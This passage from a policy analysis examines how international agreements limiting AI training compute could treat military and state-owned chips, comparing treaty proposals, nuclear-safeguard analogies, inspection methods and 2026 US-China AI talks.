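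The missing list does limited harm in the AI Act because most of the Act's duties protect people from particular products. The hospital's patients are no less safe if the ministry has a secret version of the software. But a single undisclosed run could defeat the purpose of a limit on large training runs. If a compute agreement copied Article 2(3), a government could take over 100,000 chips in a commercial data centre for a month-long national security project, complete a run of 10^26 operations, and return the chips to their usual customers. Inspectors might notice a month missing from the civilian records, but the government would not have to explain it.

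## How proposed AI agreements treat state and military compute

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention exclude AI used for military purposes. Researchers' proposals for international limits on AI training mostly count chips regardless of who owns them, so they would cover a defence ministry's data centre. The proposals differ on how large a group of chips must be before it counts, and on how much inspectors could see inside a classified building. No government has adopted any of them. The United States and China began talks on AI in 2026, but the commitments they have announced do not cover chips or inspections.

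### Schemes limited to civilian AI or to large clusters

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues exclude military AI from their proposal. They propose an international organisation that would certify whether a country regulates its civilian AI to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is based partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding treaty covers civil but not military aircraft.

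The threat of losing trade gives a government a strong reason to regulate its companies, but does little to limit a model that an army trains for itself and never sells. A country could keep its certificate and its access to imported chips while its armed forces trained models of any size. The fungibility argument about India's uranium would also apply, because chips imported for civilian companies could free other chips for military use.

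*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of only the largest clusters, with protections for trade secrets. In the 1990s, fear of losing trade secrets led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, also sets a high threshold. It covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The Army's share of the Fort Bliss data centre would qualify if it reached the 10,000 chips assumed earlier, but a 500-chip cluster at an intelligence agency would not.

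A size threshold exempts small military clusters without letting the state decide what counts as military, but it also leaves gaps. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would restrict advanced models specialised for military purposes, for example by limiting training on weapons data. They point out that a small model is often enough for a narrow military task, and such a model might need too few chips to come under the scheme.

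### A draft treaty that counts military chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a far lower threshold. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it to stop anyone building AI that could destroy humanity. Governments would promise not to carry out training runs above 10^24 operations or allow anyone in their jurisdiction to do so, which means the ban covers armies and national laboratories as well as companies.

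Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of these clusters, updated at least every 90 days, that lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and broken chips would stay on the register until the body had certified their destruction.

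Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of 2.5 H100s per Blackwell chip, seven Blackwells would exceed the 16-H100 threshold. Almost any military installation built for AI would therefore have to be declared. A warship carrying three servers with eight H100s each would also have to be declared, although a ship at sea could hardly be kept open to inspectors. A navy would probably have to carry fewer chips on board or do the computing on shore.

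The treaty would also regulate smaller training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Anyone planning one would have to report it first, hand over the code and training data for review, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. For example, if an American intelligence agency wanted to train an image-recognition model on 100 H100s for ten days, the run would take about 9 × 10^22 operations at the speed the draft assumes. The agency would have to let the technical body's staff examine its images under supervision, and the Chinese inspector could refuse to approve the run.

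For classified training data, the draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. But if the agency gives the staff too little access, the technical body can refuse to approve the training run for that reason alone. Many intelligence agencies would probably give up training models of this size rather than accept these terms.

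Armed forces would lose less if they only wanted to use existing models, since they could still use them for tasks such as analysing drone footage. The technical body could also permit larger training runs for activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medicine. The draft's examples do not include military work, and either the United States or China could veto an exception.

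These two countries would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, but unlike the five nuclear-weapon states, they would have to accept the same limits as other members. A country leaving the AI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its declared clusters, whereas the United States can withdraw plutonium from safeguards and keep it.

### What inspectors could see in a classified data centre

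The draft calls for continuous on-site checks of how declared chips are used. Inspectors could work in the building, install cameras, measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared jobs. Sensitive sites would have more automated checks but would not be exempt. According to a commentary on this article, armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but inspectors still have to rule out dangerous training at these sites.

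If the available methods cannot provide that assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. A defence ministry could therefore protect its secrets only by not using the chips. The commentary also warns that separate rules for sensitive sites might hurt the agreement if other countries saw them as unfair. Japan and West Germany raised a similar objection to unequal nuclear inspections in 1967.

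Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, had earlier reviewed the available verification methods with Lisa Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in the main AI projects and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They do not propose a military exemption, and they advise keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities so that these projects are easier to inspect.

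Scher and Thiergart would also track AI chips instead of all data centres. A rule that covered every data centre above 5 megawatts, for example, would include buildings that run a government's classified networks and contain no AI chips. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre power goes to computing other than AI. A chip register would exclude most of those buildings, although inspectors might still want to confirm that a particular building had no AI chips.

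Several of their methods would reveal less than a full inspection:

- Chips could prove roughly where they are by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but current chips are probably not secure enough against a determined government.
- A data centre could let small groups of chips exchange data quickly while allowing only a trickle between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing the jobs.
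- One country could supply a program that reads another's AI queries and reports only whether each is permitted. The principle is the same as that of the information barriers designed for plutonium.

The slow connections would hold back training because groups of chips that train a model together repeatedly share updates to its internal numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of these. If each update takes 16 bits, one full set is about 6.5 trillion bits, and the time to send it is

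6.5 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second ≈ 75 days.

A normal link of 400 billion bits per second would complete the same transfer in about 16 seconds. Answers to users are much smaller, so the slow link could still carry tens of thousands of word fragments a second. A military service could keep querying a model while inspectors confirmed that the groups were not training a model together.

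Developers could narrow this gap by sharing updates less often or by compressing each update to a single bit, which would cut the 75 days to under five. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips as an example, and one group of that size could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations alone in about 91 days. Slow connections would therefore work better for a limit of 10^26 than for the draft's stricter one.

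They also do not show what an army is using a model for, but the query-reading program could. Scher and Thiergart think such a program would take one or two years to develop and add less than 10 percent to the cost of running a model. Someone would have to examine the queries it flagged, and Scher and Thiergart suggest a committee from several countries working on isolated computers. An army would be reluctant to let that committee read a query about a planned strike. Armies would find the program easier to accept if the agreement banned a narrow activity that they rarely ask about.

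Researchers disagree about how soon such methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Scher and Thiergart say most of the approaches they list need years of development, though physical inspections could often take their place. But governments most want to avoid inspections at military sites.

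### How an exemption affects the rest of the system

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check the computing that a state declares, and they have to establish that it is not doing any more in secret. Each task has two parts:

1. The declared models and their outputs really came from the declared computing jobs.
2. The declared models, data and code meet the rules.
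3. The state has accounted for all the use of its known data centres.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

All four conditions have to be true before inspectors can conclude that a state is complying. A government that wants to cheat will violate whichever condition it thinks inspectors are least likely to check successfully. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three and a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government would build a hidden data centre, so the system would have a 30 percent chance of catching the violation.

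A military exemption would remove the third assurance. Inspectors might know where a military data centre was, but the state would not have to account for its use. They would have almost no chance of detecting a large training run there, however well they checked everything else. Exempting a data centre could therefore do more damage than failing to search for hidden ones, because the state would not need to risk hiding it.

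Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each ideally able to detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

The technical layers differ in how much they would expose. Features inside the chip could give the fullest record of its work, and a device on the network could copy the data. Both would have to analyse this information without showing it to inspectors. A power meter collects less, but it can indicate only how much computing took place. To learn its purpose, inspectors would also have to rerun some of the jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trusted. An army would then have to let its code and data leave the original machines, even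 if no foreign official read them.

Most of this equipment either does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they may work less well in armed forces. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A military project can select its staff for loyalty, keep them in separate teams and prosecute anyone who talks.

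To change these incentives, the draft treaty would protect public officials who report violations, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent them from doing so, and oblige other countries to offer them asylum. Governments would probably resist these protections strongly, since someone who knows about a secret AI cluster may know other military secrets.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

How much a state could hide depends on the size of each cluster. The draft treaty's estimates are based on an H100 performing nearly 10^15 useful operations a second, about two and a half times the speed in the earlier examples.

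| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily others could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Hard to hide, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult, even for the state's own police |

The 1,000-chip cluster poses the biggest problem for the draft's limit. It could finish a prohibited run in under two weeks, or 29 days at the slower speed, and other countries might never notice the building. If the limit were 10^26, the same cluster would need more than three years to reach it. A higher limit would therefore let inspectors ignore many small military sites, but it would also permit more powerful models.

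Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about mid-sized clusters. They think a government could hide groups of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Each group would need about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes, and roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more. They think a government could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for AI, though it would be hard.

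Twenty such groups would total 100,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days at the earlier speed if splitting them up caused no slowdown. If the split made the run take 30 percent longer, it would last about 38 days, a delay a state could easily accept. Companies have trained models across several data centres, though not yet across 20 small hidden ones.

The chips themselves are easier to trace, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. A secret military programme has probably bought its chips from a company whose sales records inspectors could check. Checking these records would work best for chips made in the future. The draft treaty estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for one to ten large hidden clusters, and seller records may not show who has those chips now.

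### Who could demand an inspection

The draft treaty borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The treaty makes no exception for military bases, although it limits each country to 20 of these inspections a year.

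The Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The host country would also have to approve the members of the inspection team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote.

This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. A defender of the draft could reply that both would have their own intelligence services, and that blocking an inspection would itself look suspicious. The draft also lets countries respond to credible evidence of a dangerous project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes, so a rival might prefer to let inspectors in. But threats of force between nuclear powers are a poor substitute for guaranteed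 access.

The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. If France declared its military clusters, both governments would learn each cluster's location and number of chips, while France would have no equal right to see American and Chinese registers. Countries with small AI programmes might accept this in return for access to chips, but France would be giving two stronger powers a list of possible targets.

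### The main proposals compared

| | Draft treaty | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Where AI chips are and who owns them | Computing that uses thousands of chips for months | How they regulate civilian AI |
| Who checks | A technical body, the United States and China | International inspectors or devices on chips | A government body or third party | An international certifying organisation |
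| Protection for secrets | More automated checks at sensitive sites | Slow connections between chips, or yes-or-no answers about queries | Confidential analysis of data from chips and sensors | Military sites are outside the scheme |
| Military compute | Included | No exemption proposed; AI data centres should stay out of sensitive bases | Military models can be subject to rules | Excluded |
| What could escape notice | Perhaps clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer | Groups of about 5,000 chips | Much small-scale use | All military compute |

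All three schemes that could cover military compute depend on access that armed forces have rarely given inspectors. The Trilateral Initiative came close to securing such access for plutonium, but only for material that the United States and Russia no longer needed. An AI cluster in daily military use is harder to inspect because its owner wants to keep using it during inspections.

### What the United States and China have agreed

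Actual agreements have been much more modest. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, to mean AI in general, so the American name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not imply that the talks cover only AI beyond human ability.

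*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue and channel, and neither passage mentions chips, data centres, declarations or inspections. Berkowitz (2026) also points out, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an American military model attacked a Chinese network by mistake, American officials could use the channel to explain, but they have not promised to do so, and China could not check the explanation.

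US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions "other safeguards" but does not describe them or any way of checking compliance.

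Bessent first described the commitment as covering "any military decisions" but later said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The second version is much narrower, since it could allow a drone to choose its own target during an operation that a general had approved. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the pledge will work in practice.

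This pledge is the only 2026 commitment that directly concerns military AI, and it regulates how armed forces make decisions, not how much compute they have. Counting chips would not help verify it, because a targeting system could run on the same hardware whether or not an officer approved each strike, and a software update could quickly remove the approval step. Inspectors would need to see command procedures and records of real operations, which are among the most closely guarded military secrets.

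The talks could still lead to rules on compute. The draft treaty's plan for reaching an agreement starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI. The next stage includes secure communication channels, advance notice of major training runs, and confidential yearly reports covering the most important AI systems and the locations and capacities of data centres. The United States and China now have a channel and a pledge on military decisions, but they have not announced any such notices or reports.

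The United States and China are still competing over chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those rented in data centres abroad. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called second-tier. These controls may slow the growth of Chinese military compute, but they do not require China to declare any of it, and they do not limit American military compute.

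## Five nuclear arrangements applied to one state's data centres

Nuclear agreements provide five possible arrangements for the military part of a state's AI compute: a voluntary offer, a separation plan like India's, an exemption for a stated purpose, inspection through information barriers, and full coverage with no exemption. They differ in how much computing goes uninspected and how hard it would be for a government to cheat. Applying all five to the same hypothetical state makes these differences measurable.

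### A hypothetical state with a million chips

The state has 1,000,000 AI chips, with 50,000 at each of 20 sites. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation, so it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the same speed as in the earlier examples. The armed forces use 40,000 chips at one site and 10,000 at each of six others, for a total of 100,000. Civilian customers use the remaining chips at those seven sites. The other 13 sites are entirely civilian.

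The state has joined an agreement that requires advance approval for any training run above 10^26 operations. A run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

where a chip-day is one chip working for 24 hours. Dividing by the number of exempt chips gives the time an exempt pool would need.

| Exempt share | Chips | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Runs of that size per year |
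|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 289 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 13 |
| 35% | 350,000 | 8 | 44 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 3 | 126 |

India's separation plan left 35 percent of its thermal reactor capacity outside safeguards. If the state exempted the same share of its chips, it could finish a run in little more than a week. For a run to take a year, the agreement would have to limit the exempt pool to about 7,900 chips, or 0.8 percent of the total.

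These times assume that all the exempt chips can work on one run without waiting for each other. The military chips are at seven sites, so a real run would probably be slower.

A limit of 10^26 operations also looks high by current standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The state's armed forces could therefore train a comparable model without approval, even at an inspected site, and with 100,000 chips it would take them less than a month. A model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations would take about nine days on 100,000 chips and 87 days on 10,000.

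In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Training totals also normally exclude the experiments a developer runs beforehand, so a newcomer would need more chip-time than these figures suggest. But training costs are falling, and a pool that seems small enough to tolerate when governments sign an agreement may later be too large.

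### Who draws the line and how the state can leave

The five models assign different powers to the state and the inspectors.

| Model | Who draws the line | What the state declares | How chips or the state can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | The state lists sites, and inspectors choose from the list | The listed sites and their chips | The state gives notice and withdraws chips or a whole site |
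| Indian-style separation | The state alone | The civilian sites and their chips | A listed site leaves only if inspectors agree that its chips are no longer usable |
| Purpose-bound exemption | The state names a military task, and inspectors agree the timing and reporting | All chips, including the number and type it wants to exempt | Exempt chips return to inspection when the task ends |
| Information barriers | Negotiators agree which yes-or-no questions the equipment will answer | The chips it submits, but not their jobs | The state cannot withdraw chips it has submitted |
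| Full coverage | The treaty covers everything | Every chip, site and large training run | The state has to leave the whole treaty, after a notice period |

### A voluntary offer

Suppose the state lists its 13 civilian sites and the inspectors have the resources to visit two, where they monitor 100,000 chips. At the end of the year, they can conclude that those chips took no part in an unapproved run, or that the state withdrew them as the agreement allows. The other 900,000 chips could together have completed a run in just over three days.

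Cheating would take the state almost no effort, because it knows which sites the inspectors have selected and can run the job at another one. A single site of 50,000 chips would need 58 days. If the state wanted to use the selected chips instead, it could give notice, withdraw them for two months and then return them.

Inspectors could learn more if every listed site had to send in records, as British nuclear facilities do. This would be fairly easy for data centres, because cloud companies already track the type of chip, the hours of use and the power drawn to bill their customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that these records are among the few that governments could use now. The records would cover all 13 sites without any visits, although a government could order a company to falsify them.

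Britain's practice of publishing its withdrawals would also be worth copying. If the state reported withdrawing 50,000 chips for 30 days, other governments could work out that this came to 1.5 million chip-days, about half of what a 10^26 run needs. They would then know that these chips alone could not have completed a prohibited run in that time, even without knowing what the chips had done.

### An Indian-style separation

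How much a separation plan exempts depends on whether the state divides its chips by cluster or by site. If it withholds only the military clusters, 100,000 chips are exempt. If it copies India's hub rule and withholds every site where sensitive work takes place, all seven shared sites are exempt, with 350,000 chips, of which 250,000 are civilian. This cuts the time for a run on the exempt chips from 29 days to 8, even though the armed forces have acquired no more chips.

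Inspectors could reach a firmer conclusion about the 13 listed sites than under a voluntary offer, because they would have access to all 13 and the state could not withdraw chips by giving notice. They would not be able to report anything about the other seven sites.

The state could get around the agreement without breaking it, because it would decide where new chips go. If it bought 200,000 chips a year and installed them all at exempt sites, the exempt pool would reach 750,000 after two years, or 54 percent of the total, and a run would take less than four days. India has the same freedom with new reactors. The state could also move capacity gradually by putting the replacements for a listed site's worn-out chips somewhere else.

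India's rule on mixed fuel, under which safeguards can apply to only part of a reactor's new plutonium, would create another gap. Under an equivalent rule for compute, the state could do 80 percent of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on exempt chips and 20 percent on listed ones. Only the listed share, 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would count, so the run would appear well under the limit. Negotiators could prevent this by counting the whole run whenever any listed chip is used.

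### Exempting chips for one military task

Under a rule like the one for submarine fuel, the state would declare all its chips and ask to exempt some for a named activity. Suppose it asks to exempt 100,000 chips to analyse satellite images. Other governments could check whether that number is plausible. If the satellites return a million images a day and the model needs 10^15 operations for each, the work comes to 10^21 operations a day. One chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so 29 chips would be enough. Even if analysts wanted a hundred times as much processing, they would need only 2,900 chips, and the state would have to explain the other 97,100.

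The benefit comes mostly from shrinking the pool of chips. With 2,900 chips, a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly three years. But the state could defeat the rule by choosing a vague task. "Intelligence analysis" could justify almost any number of chips, and the armed forces could train models on the chips they did not need for it. The agreement would have to require specific tasks, which armed forces may not want to reveal.

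Inspectors would know how many chips were exempt and for how long, but not what the chips had computed, because a chip returning from military use looks the same whatever it ran. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined government because they are meant for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, they would come into general use between mid-2032 and 2035.

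Even a perfect meter would help little with a large pool. If the armed forces kept 100,000 chips busy processing images all year, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for more than a dozen prohibited runs. A high reading would therefore not be evidence of training. A meter would be more useful for a pool whose declared task needs much less than 10^26 operations, because a higher total would show that the chips had done something else.

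### Yes-or-no answers from military clusters

Information barriers would let inspectors ask a question about the military clusters themselves, such as whether any training run there has exceeded 10^26 operations without approval. If the equipment worked, inspectors could conclude that all 100,000 military chips had followed the rule, but would learn nothing else about them.

Baker and colleagues think governments could add network taps or power sensors to existing chips, though the strongest network devices would need new hardware around the chips. They also list unsolved problems that a cheating state could exploit, such as how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial rerun of a job while hiding what the job really did.

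Splitting the work would be easier than building such a disguise. The state could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, save it, and start a second run of the same size from the saved version. Both runs would pass, but training the model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. The equipment would therefore have to add up the operations from every stage of a model's training, including any that took place elsewhere.

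False alarms would be a problem too. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in conditions where nobody was trying to fool it. If the military clusters ran 1,000 jobs a month, 10 of them training, and the software misclassified 5 percent of each kind, it would flag nine or ten training jobs and about 50 others. The armed forces would then have to produce other evidence about 50 secret jobs a month that involved no training. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, but with this many false alarms an innocent state would often have reason to refuse.

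The equipment could instead test the finished model. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Without anyone having to count operations, a device could run a military model on hidden text and show only whether its loss was above the agreed limit. But the measure doesn't capture what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers train it to write code or solve science problems. The state could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses.

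### Full coverage

With no exemption, inspectors would have access to all 20 sites and could reach a conclusion about the whole state, provided they were also confident that it had no hidden chips. To carry out a secret run, the state would have to acquire and hide a new cluster. An H100, which is about as fast as the chips in this example, cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost $3.1 billion. They would also need about 120 megawatts, based on the earlier estimate of 6 megawatts per 5,000 chips. Under a voluntary offer or a separation plan, the same run would cost little more than the electricity, because the state already owns the chips and may lawfully keep them from inspectors.

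The state could also commit a smaller, cheaper fraud. Diverting 1 percent of a million registered chips would give it 10,000, enough to complete a run in 289 days. It could move them to a hidden building and either report them as broken or leave them on the register. If they stayed on the register, checking a random sample of 300 chips would probably expose the fraud, as it would with containers of plutonium. To prevent false reports of breakage, inspectors would need to see the remains of broken chips.

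Ansari argues that equipment for verifying AI treaties should make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That seems right for a register, since a missing chip or broken seal would give inspectors a reason to investigate before the year was over.

Full coverage gives inspectors the strongest conclusion of the five arrangements, but it requires the armed forces to accept monitoring of 100,000 chips they use every day. The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved something similar by abolishing the weapons, which would not be an option for general-purpose chips. A government that rejected full coverage might still accept an exemption of limited size.

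### The fungibility argument for chips

Imports can enlarge an exempt pool even if every imported chip stays under inspection at a civilian site. Suppose the hypothetical state makes 200,000 chips a year, too few to meet demand of 200,000 from its companies and 100,000 from its armed forces. If it now imports 100,000 chips for its civilian sites, the companies need only 100,000 domestic ones and the armed forces can have the other 100,000. The exempt pool doubles to 200,000, and the time for a 10^26 run falls from 29 days to about two weeks.

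The argument assumes that, without imports, the armed forces would have had to wait for chips. If the government always supplied them first, they would get their 100,000 chips anyway, and the imports would benefit only the companies. The two sides in the debate over India's uranium disagreed about much the same thing.

### Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output in China

China is the most important real case because it makes its own AI chips, does not have enough of them and has been able to import some American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production, so Huawei cannot easily make more when demand rises. Each chip that a Chinese company does not need is therefore available to someone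 else.

The main legal import has been Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory. One H200 has the computing power of 1.7 average Huawei chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, gives figures that allow a rough comparison with Huawei's output. The first row assumes that "several" companies means five.

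| H200 chips | Number | Share of Huawei's 2026 output, by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained by several internet companies, about 10,000 each | 50,000 | 6% |
| Reported upper limit on Chinese approvals | 200,000 | 23% |
| In storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval | 600,000 | 68% |

Imports probably replace some domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, and will use Chinese ones at extra cost when they cannot. If all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong entered the country, they could in principle free a large part of Huawei's yearly output for other users, including the armed forces.

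That was not happening in late 2026. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company did not explain why, but Beijing had already refused to approve large-scale imports. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the Chinese government would rather build up demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A government that mainly wanted to free domestic chips for its armed forces would have had good reason to let the H200s in.

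China's armed forces may not depend on this substitution. A pool with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would take 11 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, and Beijing could order Huawei to reserve that many chips. Imports would then replace some of the chips that Chinese companies lost, without changing how many the military gets. The production and sales figures do not show what the armed forces buy, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage is holding them back.

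Chips are also less interchangeable than uranium. Half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are 950PRs, which use slower memory and suit the first stage of inference, when a model processes a prompt. If imports freed these chips for military use, the chips would be more useful for running models than for training them. Chinese officials have reportedly told companies to use H200s for training and give priority to Chinese chips for inference. If companies follow those instructions, many domestic chips will stay in civilian use no matter how many H200s arrive.

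These points weaken the fungibility argument for China in 2026, but do not refute it. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep its export controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. Huawei's shortfall also supports the fungibility argument, since each import relieves more pressure when domestic chips are scarce. That pressure was considerable by the end of October, when an H200 server cost about three times as much in China as a year before. Supporters of exports can reply that imports take customers from Huawei and slow the growth of an industry that could later supply the armed forces. Beijing's reluctance to approve the H200s suggests that it takes this possibility seriously.

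A company can also free up domestic chips by renting computing power abroad, which an agreement that tracked only imported chips would miss. American rules issued on 16 November 2026 bar advanced US chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, and Technopolis News reports that these data centres will have to certify that they have none.

### Declaring the pool without opening it

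Inspectors cannot detect substitution by watching civilian sites, but they could see its effect if the state had to declare how many chips are exempt. In the hypothetical state, the declared number would rise from 100,000 to 200,000 in the year after the imports. Other governments could then ask why, or sell the state more chips only if it accepted a limit on that number.

They could check the total without entering a military building by using a calculation similar to nuclear material accounting:

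exempt chips = chips made or imported − chips scrapped − chips counted at civilian sites.

If the state has acquired 1,050,000 chips, scrapped 50,000 and opened 900,000 to inspection, the exempt pool should be 100,000. A 1 percent error in the number acquired would change the result by about 10,000 chips, so the estimated time for a 10^26 run would range from 26 to 32 days, which is precise enough to be useful. The calculation works best for imported chips, because the seller has its own records. For domestic chips, inspectors would need access to the factories, since outside estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI's best estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, but its range extends to 6 percent.

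Power use offers a separate check. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough now to estimate computing activity roughly, but not to distinguish AI from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. This matters less for a ceiling on the pool, because other work would only make the number of AI chips look larger than it is. If the military clusters draw 120 megawatts, they cannot be running many more than 100,000 chips of the declared type.

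The state could still replace the chips with better ones. Nvidia claims its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. An upgrade of that size would cut the 29 days to about 5 with no change in power use. The declaration would therefore have to include the chip type, and inspectors might need to check deliveries at the gate, as they did at the missile factory in Votkinsk.

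Other governments could use a declared total to calculate the shortest time a training run could take, though the state could still train a model in secret. If the armed forces objected to revealing their exact strength, other governments might accept a range. If the state promised to exempt no more than 150,000 chips of the current type, a 10^26 FLOP run on those chips would take at least 19 days.

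The state could also shrink the pool of exempt chips, with little loss of secrecy, by exempting clusters instead of whole sites. By contrast, inspecting 13 civilian sites instead of two would make cheating at those sites much harder but would not slow a run on the exempt chips.

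## Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

Inspectors could count an exempt pool of AI chips much as they count plutonium, but they would learn less from the count. Operators can quickly switch a chip to a different task, the models it produces can be copied, and the amount of computing needed for a given result falls every year. The politics also differ, because nuclear safeguards rest on a bargain between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, and governments have agreed on no such division for AI.

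### A chip keeps no record of its work

Plutonium's mix of isotopes shows roughly how long the fuel it came from stayed in a reactor, and its decay products show when it was last purified. Inspectors who arrive months late can still weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the accounting records.

A chip used to train a prohibited model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather. Its operator can erase the memory and edit the logs. An inspector who visits after the job has ended can count the chips but cannot work out what they were used for, so monitoring has to happen while they are running.

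Metering electricity is the closest equivalent to weighing computation, since every operation uses some energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power meter could miss. But the energy used per operation varies with the format and values of the numbers, where the chip stores them, and the voltage, all of which the operator controls.

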